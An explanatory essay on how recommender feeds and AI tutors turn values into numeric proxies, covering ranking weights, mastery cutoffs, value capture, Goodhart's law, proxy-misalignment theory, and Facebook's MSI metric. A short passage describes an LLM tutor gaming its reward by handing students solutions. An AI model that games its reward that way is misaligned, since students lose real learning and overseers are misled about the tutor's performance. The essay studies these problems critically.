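# Representing moral reasoning in recommender and tutoring systems without reducing it to measurable proxies

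## How recommenders and tutors turn values into numbers

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as social media posts, songs or news stories, for a particular person. An AI tutor is software that sets exercises, responds to a student's answers and gives hints. Recent versions do this through ordinary conversation. Both kinds of system make choices that involve moral judgment when people make them. An editor who leads with one story rather than another judges that it deserves the public's attention, and a teacher who holds back an answer judges that the student will gain more from working it out.

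Software mostly makes these choices by comparing numbers it calculates. Designers cannot measure understanding, friendship or an informed public directly, so they pick something they can measure, such as correct answers or comments, and build the system to produce more of it. The measurable quantity is a proxy, and what it stands in for is the target value.

### How a feed ranks posts

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a design that many commercial recommenders share. They drew partly on the experience of several team members who had worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, since companies publish little about how their systems work. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand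 candidates. A more careful model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones go to the top. Many systems then re-rank the selected items, for instance to stop one topic from filling the screen.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version step by step. That version gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, discards any older than 48 hours, and predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each remaining post, including likes, replies and reposts. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, calls such systems actuarial. They estimate a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers.

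Each prediction is a probability, and the ranking formula combines the probabilities in a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

Here each p is the probability of one reaction, and each w is its weight, the number of points the company assigns to it. *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from the German technology site heise online, says X's 2026 feed also predicts unwelcome reactions, such as muting, blocking and reporting. A negative weight on these lowers a post's score.

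Suppose a feed ranks two posts by their reactions, with 1 point for a like, 2 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Post A is a neighbour's photograph of a repaired playground, and post B is an angry claim about the town's mayor.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with replies at 5 | Score with replies at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (playground) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
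| Post B (mayor) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Post A scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50 and post B scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the photograph comes first. If the reply weight rises to 10 while the posts, the user, the predictions and the other weights stay the same, the claim about the mayor comes first. The order flips once a reply is worth more than about 6.7 likes.

Choosing the weight is therefore a value judgement. Engineers can test a prediction by checking whether about 2 in 100 of the posts given a 2 percent chance of a reply get one, but no record of behaviour can show that a reply is worth five likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) also distinguishes the model's forecasting from the platform's judgement in setting the weights. A company that picks its weights by experiment, keeping whichever set brings the most users back the next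 day, has made its judgement earlier, in deciding that the weights should serve return visits. The judgements also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust their weights frequently. X kept the weighted sum when it updated its prediction model in January 2026, but in the weights it published that August, a reply had fallen from 13.5 points to 5.

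Whatever weights a designer chooses, a weighted sum also lets every reaction substitute for every other at a fixed rate, so enough likes can make up for an expected lack of replies. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. A designer who believes that no number of likes compensates for a lack of discussion cannot express that belief through weights and needs a different formula. Li and Gao propose one that shrinks a post's whole score when the predicted number of replies and quotations is too low. They simulated X's 2023 ranking with data from the 2024 American election. Changing the weights did little or nothing to shift exposure away from posts linking to unreliable sources, whereas formulas of the new type did shift it. A simulation cannot show how real users would respond, but the fixed rates follow from the formula itself, however users behave.

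Feeds of this kind optimise for engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people believe to correlate with value to users, platforms or others, so it is a proxy by definition. They add that ranking by engagement may or may not produce that value, which is why many systems also use other signals, such as the credibility of a source. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, complain that recommender researchers tend to forget the difference between engagement and value, and treat a handful of clicks as a record of what people truly prefer.

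### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

Older tutoring systems estimate the probability that a student has mastered each skill and revise the estimate after every answer. The classic method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, dates from 1994, and *StanBKT* (2026) still counts it among the most widely applied models of students. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) lists the four probabilities the method needs for each skill: that the student had mastered it before practising, that the student learns it at each attempt, that the student slips (answers wrongly despite mastery), and that the student makes a lucky guess.

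*BEAGLE* (2026), a project that simulates learners, sets the probability of prior mastery at 0.10, of learning at 0.25, of a slip at 0.05 and of a guess at 0.20. A student could answer the first question correctly through mastery, with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, or through a guess, with probability 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. After a correct answer, the estimated probability of mastery is therefore 0.095 out of 0.275, or about 0.35. The model then adds a quarter of the remaining 0.65, for the chance that the exercise itself taught the skill, which raises the estimate to 0.51. A second correct answer raises it to 0.87 and a third to 0.98.

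The tutor moves the student on when the estimate passes a cutoff, traditionally 0.95, so here three right answers in a row are enough. Even a wrong first answer would have raised the estimate, from 0.10 to 0.26, because the formula includes a chance that the student learns from each attempt, right or wrong. The standard model has no term for forgetting, so it treats a mastered skill as permanent.

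A tutor's estimate of mastery is a forecast, like a feed's predictions, and setting the cutoff takes the same sort of judgement as setting a feed's weights. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, ran six models on four public sets of student records. On a set from American middle-school mathematics, they counted how often a student practising a given skill would reach a cutoff of 0.80. The figure was 88.9 percent with Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and 11.3 percent with a neural network. Part of the difference is that the network estimates a different quantity, the probability that the next answer will be right.

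Meng and colleagues then scored each cutoff with a formula that rewards correct answers after the student moves on and penalizes extra practice and failure to reach the cutoff. The best cutoff shifted as they changed the penalties. Under strict cutoffs, students with strong records advanced up to 3.26 times as often as those with weak ones. No one can tell from the answer records how to weigh one student's wasted hour against another's shaky grasp of fractions.

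### Tutors built on language models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tutor built on one can discuss almost any subject without a list of skills. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) points out that such models do not inherently track what a student knows, so designers have to add this. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies and found an explicit model of the student's knowledge in only 20.

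The tutor's behavior depends instead on its instructions and its training. The instructions are the system prompt, which the developer writes and the model receives before the student's messages. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) sets out 20 such prompts for a single high-school tutor, one of which includes "NEVER reveal the direct answer". Unlike a weight, a prompt can express a teaching principle in words, but those words may have less effect than the developer hopes. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned students to tutors with different teaching emphases in their prompts. All the prompts had the same basic rules, including a ban on direct answers, and the differences between them had no significant effect on exam results or engagement.

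Training changes the model itself. Developers can supply examples of the behavior they want. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) describes how Google added examples of good teaching to the later stage of training for LearnLM, its model for education. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores what it has just done. The tutor replies, often to a simulated student, and a scoring rule, which may be another model, grades the reply or the whole conversation. The training procedure then adjusts the tutor to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

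Anything the designers leave out of the scoring rule has no influence on this process. If the rule counts solved problems, a tutor can earn the reward by giving students the solutions. Adak and colleagues write that rewards for single replies are easy to train on but also easy to game, while delayed results reflect students' learning more closely but are noisy.

### From a concept to a metric

Companies try to build values other than engagement into their systems. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found three steps that recur across cases. Designers name a concept, such as clickbait or healthy conversation. They operationalise it by devising a procedure for detecting and counting instances. Then they adjust the system to raise or lower the count.

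Early recommenders favoured whatever people were likely to click, so they promoted clickbait, articles with attention-grabbing headlines, over good articles. Designers identified the problem and tried simple measures, such as how long a reader spent on the page before coming back. Later they paid people to label examples and used the labels to train classifiers, models that sort items into categories. A company can include a classifier's output in the training objective, use it to decide which product changes to launch, or use it to demote individual posts. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues judge that classifiers worked better than the hand-made measures, and that the general method has succeeded on a variety of problems.

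Moral content can drop out at any of the three steps. Designers can't name problems they don't notice, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that this privileges the designers' own moral views. During adjustment, somebody has to weigh the new number against the old ones and decide how much engagement the company will give up for it. The greatest loss probably occurs during operationalisation. A person may label a headline as clickbait because it deceives readers or wastes their time, but the label doesn't record that reason. Bekavac and Mayer found an extreme case in X's code, where the language model Grok can tag posts as "spam" or "slop" and nothing in the release defines either word. Grok's instructions may contain criteria, but the ranking code receives only the tag.

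There is a good argument for accepting some reduction of values to numbers. Stray, Halevy and colleagues, in their 2022 preprint, observe that keeping false stories out of a news feed doesn't settle which true ones to show. A recommender has to put something at the top, so it needs a definition of the good as well as a list of things to avoid.

### Preferences, values, norms and reasons

Everyday speech often blurs the differences between preferences, values, norms and reasons. Suppose Lena has promised to help a friend move house but would rather stay in and watch a series. That is a preference, because she ranks one option above another. She also cares about the friendship, which makes it a value under the definition that Stray, Halevy and colleagues borrow from the design literature, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". People in her circle expect one another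 to keep promises, and a shared standard of conduct like this is a norm. The friend also has to be out of the flat by evening, and nobody else is coming to help. This counts in favour of going however little Lena feels like it. Philosophers use the term "normative reason" for a fact that counts in favour of or against an action.

Recommenders can access preferences most easily, mainly revealed preferences, which observers infer from behaviour. Stated preferences are what people say they prefer when asked. If Lena stays in, the streaming service records an evening of viewing and offers her more of the same, whether or not she regrets it the next morning. Stated and revealed preferences often differ. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect.

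Now suppose the friend calls to say that the landlord has allowed another week. Lena still likes the series and values the friendship as much as before, but her reason for going on Saturday is gone, as anyone who knew that reason could see. A system that had stored only a high score for "help with the move" could not connect the phone call with the score. Its designers would have to wait for new data or anticipate the case.

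Explanation differs from justification in a similar way. An explanation describes how a decision was made. For example, post B went to the top because the model gave it a 5 percent chance of a reply and a reply earned 10 points. A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. For post B, it would have to show why replies deserve 10 points even when they are replies to an angry claim about the mayor.

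Feeds and tutors both raise the question of whether a system can represent why something matters, or only how much it matters. Any system that has to choose must rank its options, and numbers are enough for that as long as they change when the reasons behind them change. They are less adequate if people begin to guide their own decisions by the numbers, so that a simplified version of a value comes to dominate their reasoning. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture.

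## Why a good measure can still displace the value it measures

Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) begins with a holiday that a relative of his took in Europe with two old friends. The relative had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but the friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and had a daily target. They skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their steps. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, since the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about and could have guided them without such a decision.

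### From a rich value to a simple metric

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still taking shape. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit and usually simplified version of a value. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life.

The last condition excludes most everyday uses of numbers. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. Nguyen doesn't object to this, because the person still judges the target by a fuller idea of health. It would be capture if they kept pursuing the step count on injured knees. Capture can also be hard to see from outside. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its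 citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, and a questionnaire about the academic's values would not detect it.

The argument against capture starts from how people find values that suit them. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen holds that people try a goal, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjust it. As a rock climber, Nguyen pursued higher difficulty grades until his progress stalled and he dreaded his climbing days. He then looked for interesting routes he could climb gracefully, and enjoyed the sport again.

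Institutional metrics are hard to adjust in this way, for reasons Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter. A written comment on an essay can address whatever matters in that essay, but readers need to know something about the course and the student to understand it, and nobody can average a thousand such comments. A grade leaves out that context, which makes it easy for strangers to use. Old English land measures differed in a similar way. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was larger in poor country than in a fertile valley, and only locals could judge it. An acre is the same everywhere, so a distant office can administer it, but a figure in acres leaves out whether the land can feed anyone. If each person could redefine the unit, the institution could no longer compare or add up the results.

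Someone who adopts such a metric as a personal value therefore adopts something that other people designed for other purposes. Nguyen describes this as outsourcing deliberation about the value. He treats it as a trade in which the person gains clarity, motivation and an easy way to justify their choices, and he doesn't claim that it is always a bad one. The drawback remains even when people consent. Many people buy a step counter because they hope it will change what motivates them, but they can only accept or refuse its way of counting as a whole.

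Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools, applicants often read about them, visited them and asked themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools prepared students for corporate work, others for research or social activism. The ranking formula gave most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment rate. A school that put its effort into serving a poor neighbourhood fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most schools abandoned their distinctive missions. Nguyen treats the administrators' behaviour as a response to incentives, because they may have valued the same things as before. He finds value capture among the applicants, because Espeland and Sauder's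 reading of online discussions suggested that most of them assumed the highest-ranked school was the best.

Employers also look at the rankings, so an ambitious applicant whose values had not changed might have written the same posts, and Nguyen accepts that some did. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a cleaner case. Its committee published the index with a long report on how crude the number was. The committee attached no reward to a high rank, although national prestige is a kind of reward. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, readers largely ignored the report and governments became intent on raising their rank.

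### How value capture differs from Goodhart's law

A more familiar complaint about metrics is Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy stops being a good guide to what it stood for once people optimise for it. EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Researchers may respond by splitting one paper into three, making the count a worse measure of how much they have found out.

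The law school ranking rewarded a high rejection rate, presumably as a sign of an elite school. Nguyen reports in *The Score* (2026), a book for general readers, that many schools began spending heavily to attract unlikely applicants just to have more people to reject. Rejection rates rose and became a worse guide to a school's quality. Administrators could have done this cynically, without any change in their own values.

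By contrast, the measure may have worked perfectly on the European holiday. Suppose the wristbands counted steps correctly and the friends got fitter, so that steps remained as good a guide to fitness as before. The friends still missed the opera, and a more accurate device would not have changed that.

Nguyen's argument needs some gap between the measure and the value. In an excerpt from the book, *What’s Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, he allows that value capture might not matter if institutional metrics matched the value exactly, but says they almost never do. Under Goodhart's law, the gap widens as people optimise the measure, but value capture can do harm even if the gap stays the same, because people stop checking the measure against what they wanted from it.

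### What games add to the argument

*The Score* keeps the paper's definition and adds a puzzle. Players find the scoring systems of chess and basketball liberating, even though these are as rigid and explicit as any ranking. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Nguyen told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he had long thought the problem with institutional scores was their explicitness, and that it took him about a year to see games as a counterexample.

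His answer is that people can change a game or leave it. Players can invent a house rule or take up something else, and nobody needs to compare a chess result with a basketball score. Many want to win only while the game lasts, for the sake of the struggle. An institution needs comparable numbers, so its members can't adjust them. They also can't leave as easily. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a radio episode about the book, points out that people can quit a game without consequence but can lose their job for ignoring targets at work.

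The book also shows how a search for agreement can replace a value without anyone intending it. Skateboarding judges disagree about which trick is the most graceful, but anyone can measure the height of a jump. Contest organisers who switch from grace to height have, in Nguyen's words, "changed the topic" rather than found a better measure of grace. He offers less on remedies. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes him admitting that escaping other people's scoring systems is "incredibly hard" and that he has no great answer.

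### Test scores and the purposes of education

The educational theorist Gert Biesta (2008) made a parallel argument about schools when international league tables of test results were shaping education policy. *Good education in an age of measurement* distinguishes a measurement's technical validity from its normative validity. A test has technical validity if it measures what its designers intend. It has normative validity if it measures what people value, and lacks it if people chose what was easy to measure and then came to value that. Even a perfectly reliable arithmetic test may lack normative validity, because that depends on what arithmetic lessons are for. Biesta invokes David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do, so no amount of test data can settle what the lessons are for.

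Some words hide the problem because they sound like values. An "effective" lesson reliably brings about some outcome, but that outcome may not be desirable, so Biesta wants people to ask "Effective for what?" and "Effective for whom?" He similarly objects that "learning" names a process without specifying what students learn or why. A company that advertises more learning per hour leaves out the same information.

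Biesta distinguishes three functions of education to make the discussion of its purpose more precise. Qualification gives people the knowledge, skills and understanding to do something, such as practise a trade or follow an election. Socialisation brings them into existing social, cultural and political orders, with their norms and traditions. Subjectification is his term for becoming a person with some independence from those orders. The three overlap in practice and can conflict, particularly subjectification with the other two.

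Biesta finds three purposes of education even in mathematics: qualification, socialisation and subjectification. Students who practise division gain a skill (qualification). The prominence of mathematics in the curriculum and in tests also teaches them that it is important, and lessons can draw them into mathematical reasoning as a social practice (socialisation). A teacher who treats division as a question of fair shares, or encourages students to use mathematics to challenge common sense, may help them think more independently (subjectification). A tutor that estimates mastery of division from right and wrong answers, as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing does, records progress only in qualification.

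Biesta leaves open how much each purpose should count because he wants a democratic society to keep debating it. His paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often easy measurement has displaced that debate. Unlike Nguyen's argument, his doesn't require anyone's personal values to change, because a ministry can fund whatever raises scores even while every teacher still knows what else education is for.

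### What happens to the goods a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically what can happen when a measure omits things people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine is given a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy as far as the resources allow. In their illustration, a recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, the designers' total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

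As long as there is some left of a good the proxy omits, the machine can trade a little of it for more of a good the proxy counts. So if this process settles, every omitted good ends at its minimum.

Suppose three goods, A, B and C, share a budget of 10, and total utility is the sum of their square roots, so each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. An even split gives the maximum utility, 3 × √3.33, or 5.48. Maximizing a proxy that adds only the square roots of A and B moves the whole budget into those two goods, and utility ends at 2 × √5, or 4.47. The table shows the budget shifting from a starting point where most of it goes to C. The last column uses natural logarithms instead of square roots. The two scales are not comparable, so only the changes within a column matter.

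| A and B, each | C | Utility with square roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.83 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.28 | 3.18 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.41 | 3.47 |
| 4.95 | 0.1 | 4.77 | 0.90 |
| 4.995 | 0.01 | 4.57 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.47 | falls without limit |

Square roots suit a good that people would miss but could do without. With them, optimizing the incomplete proxy keeps utility above its starting level until C is down to about 0.15, and utility can't fall below 4.47. If C had started with 9 of the 10 units, utility would have begun at 4.41, so even complete neglect of C would have been a slight improvement. Logarithms suit a good that people cannot do without, because each tenfold cut in C subtracts 2.3 from utility, and A and B can't keep making up for this when neither can exceed 5.

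Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy must eventually push utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above it must form a compact set, which loosely means that any sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. The square-root case fails the second condition because C reaches its minimum of zero while utility is still 4.47.

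The model also assumes that measured and omitted goods compete once all resources are in use. That won't always hold in a classroom, where students who come to enjoy mathematics may also score better. The model also keeps the person's utility function fixed, so it can represent a proxy ruining something people still value, but not people ceasing to value it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Nguyen's argument or depend on it.

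### The case for metrics

Parents and voters can't sit in on every lesson, and professionals who ask outsiders to trust their judgement may be protecting themselves. Nguyen concedes in *The Score* that metrics can make opaque institutions accountable and help remove bias. 99% Invisible recounts his example of the New York police, who began counting arrests and cases closed. At first the numbers exposed corruption and bias. Later, officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes and to write speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits that he learned this history from *The Wire*, a television drama, so it is better as an illustration of Goodhart's law than as evidence for it.

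Neither Nguyen nor Biesta wants institutions to do without metrics, and accountability is a good reason to keep them. Portability makes a metric a poor personal value, but outsiders need it to hold institutions accountable, and they can have it without any applicant or student adopting the number as a goal. Biesta grants that measurement has brought facts into debates that used to run on opinion, and that league tables rest partly on a demand for equal quality for everyone. He objects that the tables often reduce accountability to a choice among fixed options. Parents can compare schools by their scores but get no say in what the scores should cover.

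The bias argument is more awkward for the critics. Mounk complains that they compare standardised tests with perfection rather than with the alternatives, such as personal statements that wealthy families can pay to improve. He says all the studies find American admissions tests less discriminatory than those alternatives, but he doesn't name any of the studies. He adds that when people judge without official metrics, they tend to develop secret ones. In an American letter of recommendation, for example, the choice between "strongly" and "enthusiastically" can carry more information than the paragraphs above it.

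Nguyen answers that a perfectly objective number may still cover only what is easy to count, as lifespan figures leave out happiness. Both points can be true. A university choosing among strangers may do best with a narrow test that treats them evenly, and a critic who wants to abolish it has to show that the replacement is fairer. But applying a measure fairly doesn't show that it is normatively valid. A tutoring system could assess rich and poor students equally accurately and still neglect two of Biesta's three purposes of education for all of them.

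Another reply is to let the people affected choose the metric. Nguyen tells a slightly fictionalised story of humanities departments at his university that did so when they needed to defend themselves against budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted creative work and a range of intellectual interests, but nobody knew how to track those over the years, so the departments dropped them. He calls this loss of detail value swamping, and it happens even to metrics that people write for themselves when those metrics have to work at scale. The proposal also assumes that successful measurement leaves enough freedom to follow stakeholders' values. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge argues that its defenders have not shown this.

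Weak optimisation and frequent revision are the best replies to the formal result. In the table, a machine that stops at the even split does only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitable proxy is safe if the machine leaves the omitted goods untouched. They also prove that revising the proxy can keep improving matters if the machine wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the revisions, and always works on the goods that matter most at the margin. At the start of the table those are A and B. Once C has fallen to 2, an extra unit of C is worth more than one of A or B, so the proxy has to include C. If the machine may waste resources, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it off immediately. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws a comparison with contracts that the parties leave incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate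 when they know more.

Revising a proxy depends on somebody knowing how much the values it omits matter. That knowledge has to come from unmeasured judgement, which defenders of metrics distrust and value capture can erode. Nguyen's sensible step-counter, who checks every few months whether walking has helped, is revising a proxy. But Nguyen has heard from many people who began that way and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. Frequent revision therefore addresses the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem only while the people revising the proxy keep their fuller values.

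Nguyen proposes value federalism, in which values are specified at different scales, much as a country sets laws at national, state or city level. Cutting carbon emissions requires a target that everyone can understand, and he thinks this is worth the loss of nuance. He sees much less reason for everyone to define fitness, musical taste or family life the same way. The usefulness of a measure can also depend on scale. A sudden jump in a nation's average body mass index is a useful warning for health officials, but the index is a poor guide to one person's health. Recommender and tutoring systems fit awkwardly into this scheme because a single company can apply one formula to millions of people in matters that Nguyen would leave to individuals and small groups.

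## Facebook and Twitter: engagement as a stand-in for what people value

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the app. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice, and show fewer videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

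Facebook also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents.

### From conversations to points

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting,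 which may differ from what they found meaningful.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 according to Metz; 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Roughly speaking, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This reflected the survey's main finding, that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about how they interacted.

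The formula scored comments without regard to what they said. A comment consoling a friend whose dog had died and a comment insulting that friend's politics both earned 30 points. A six-word abusive comment from a stranger earned 9, as much as nine likes at full value. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed not to have covered the content of posts or comments at all.

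### What the points rewarded

The change partly worked as Facebook had hoped. The fall in comments slowed, the number of daily users mostly improved, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The reports conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which it fell, while Metz, citing a 2019 note, reports that it rose. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

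That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti had a stake in the complaint, because BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of the year. A Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story may attract both.

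Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. The incentive these parties described was real, though they also had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own nastiness. This is a case of Goodhart's law, because comments became a worse sign of worthwhile conversation as publishers and parties learned to provoke them.

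Data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

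This looks like value capture, because Facebook had created a number to represent good interactions and now used it to decide whether to make interactions less harmful. But Facebook readily gave up the metric when it hurt growth. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India. By the end of September they were putting more video back into feeds in 11 countries, although Zuckerberg had set out to reduce passive video watching. Growth seems to have mattered more to the company than the metric or the value behind it.

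### The weight of an angry face

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, traces how Facebook weighted the "angry" reaction over several years. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry" and "love", as five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and so signalled a stronger impression. An "angry" reaction didn't show what the user was angry about. Zuckerberg once suggested that people use it to show they disliked a post, even though pressing it made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

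By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Some employees wanted to give these reactions less weight. Others replied that anger is a core human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on posts that provoke it. Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. According to a planning document quoted by Metz, staff had considered 0.5 for "angry" and consulted the communications team about which figure would be "more externally defendable".

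After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that coverage of the angry reaction neglected "love", which had the same weight and about 25 times as many clicks. This is a fair correction to the impression that Facebook's ranking depended mainly on anger, but the problem remains because a reaction that is rare overall can still make a large difference to the posts where it is concentrated.

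Facebook disputed the broader charge. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had based MSI on significant research and had tested several versions before launch. The company told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes*, that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. It said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that engagement with friends and family was still better for people than the alternative. Both points could be true even if the formula rewarded hostility. The documents mostly record what employees believed and what parties told them, and they can't show how divided people would have been under another ranking.

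### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two rankings directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter, now X, at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

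Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported how they felt, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side. The study needed the chronological list because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. It needed the question about what people wanted because some users might prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow.

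The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
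| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The researchers had predicted that the engagement ranking would leave readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies keep whichever ranking brings people back, and that people would come back if they felt good. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

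Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological one. If time spent is treated as a revealed preference, users liked the engagement ranking better. Their ratings favored it only weakly for tweets as a whole, and favored the chronological ranking for political tweets.

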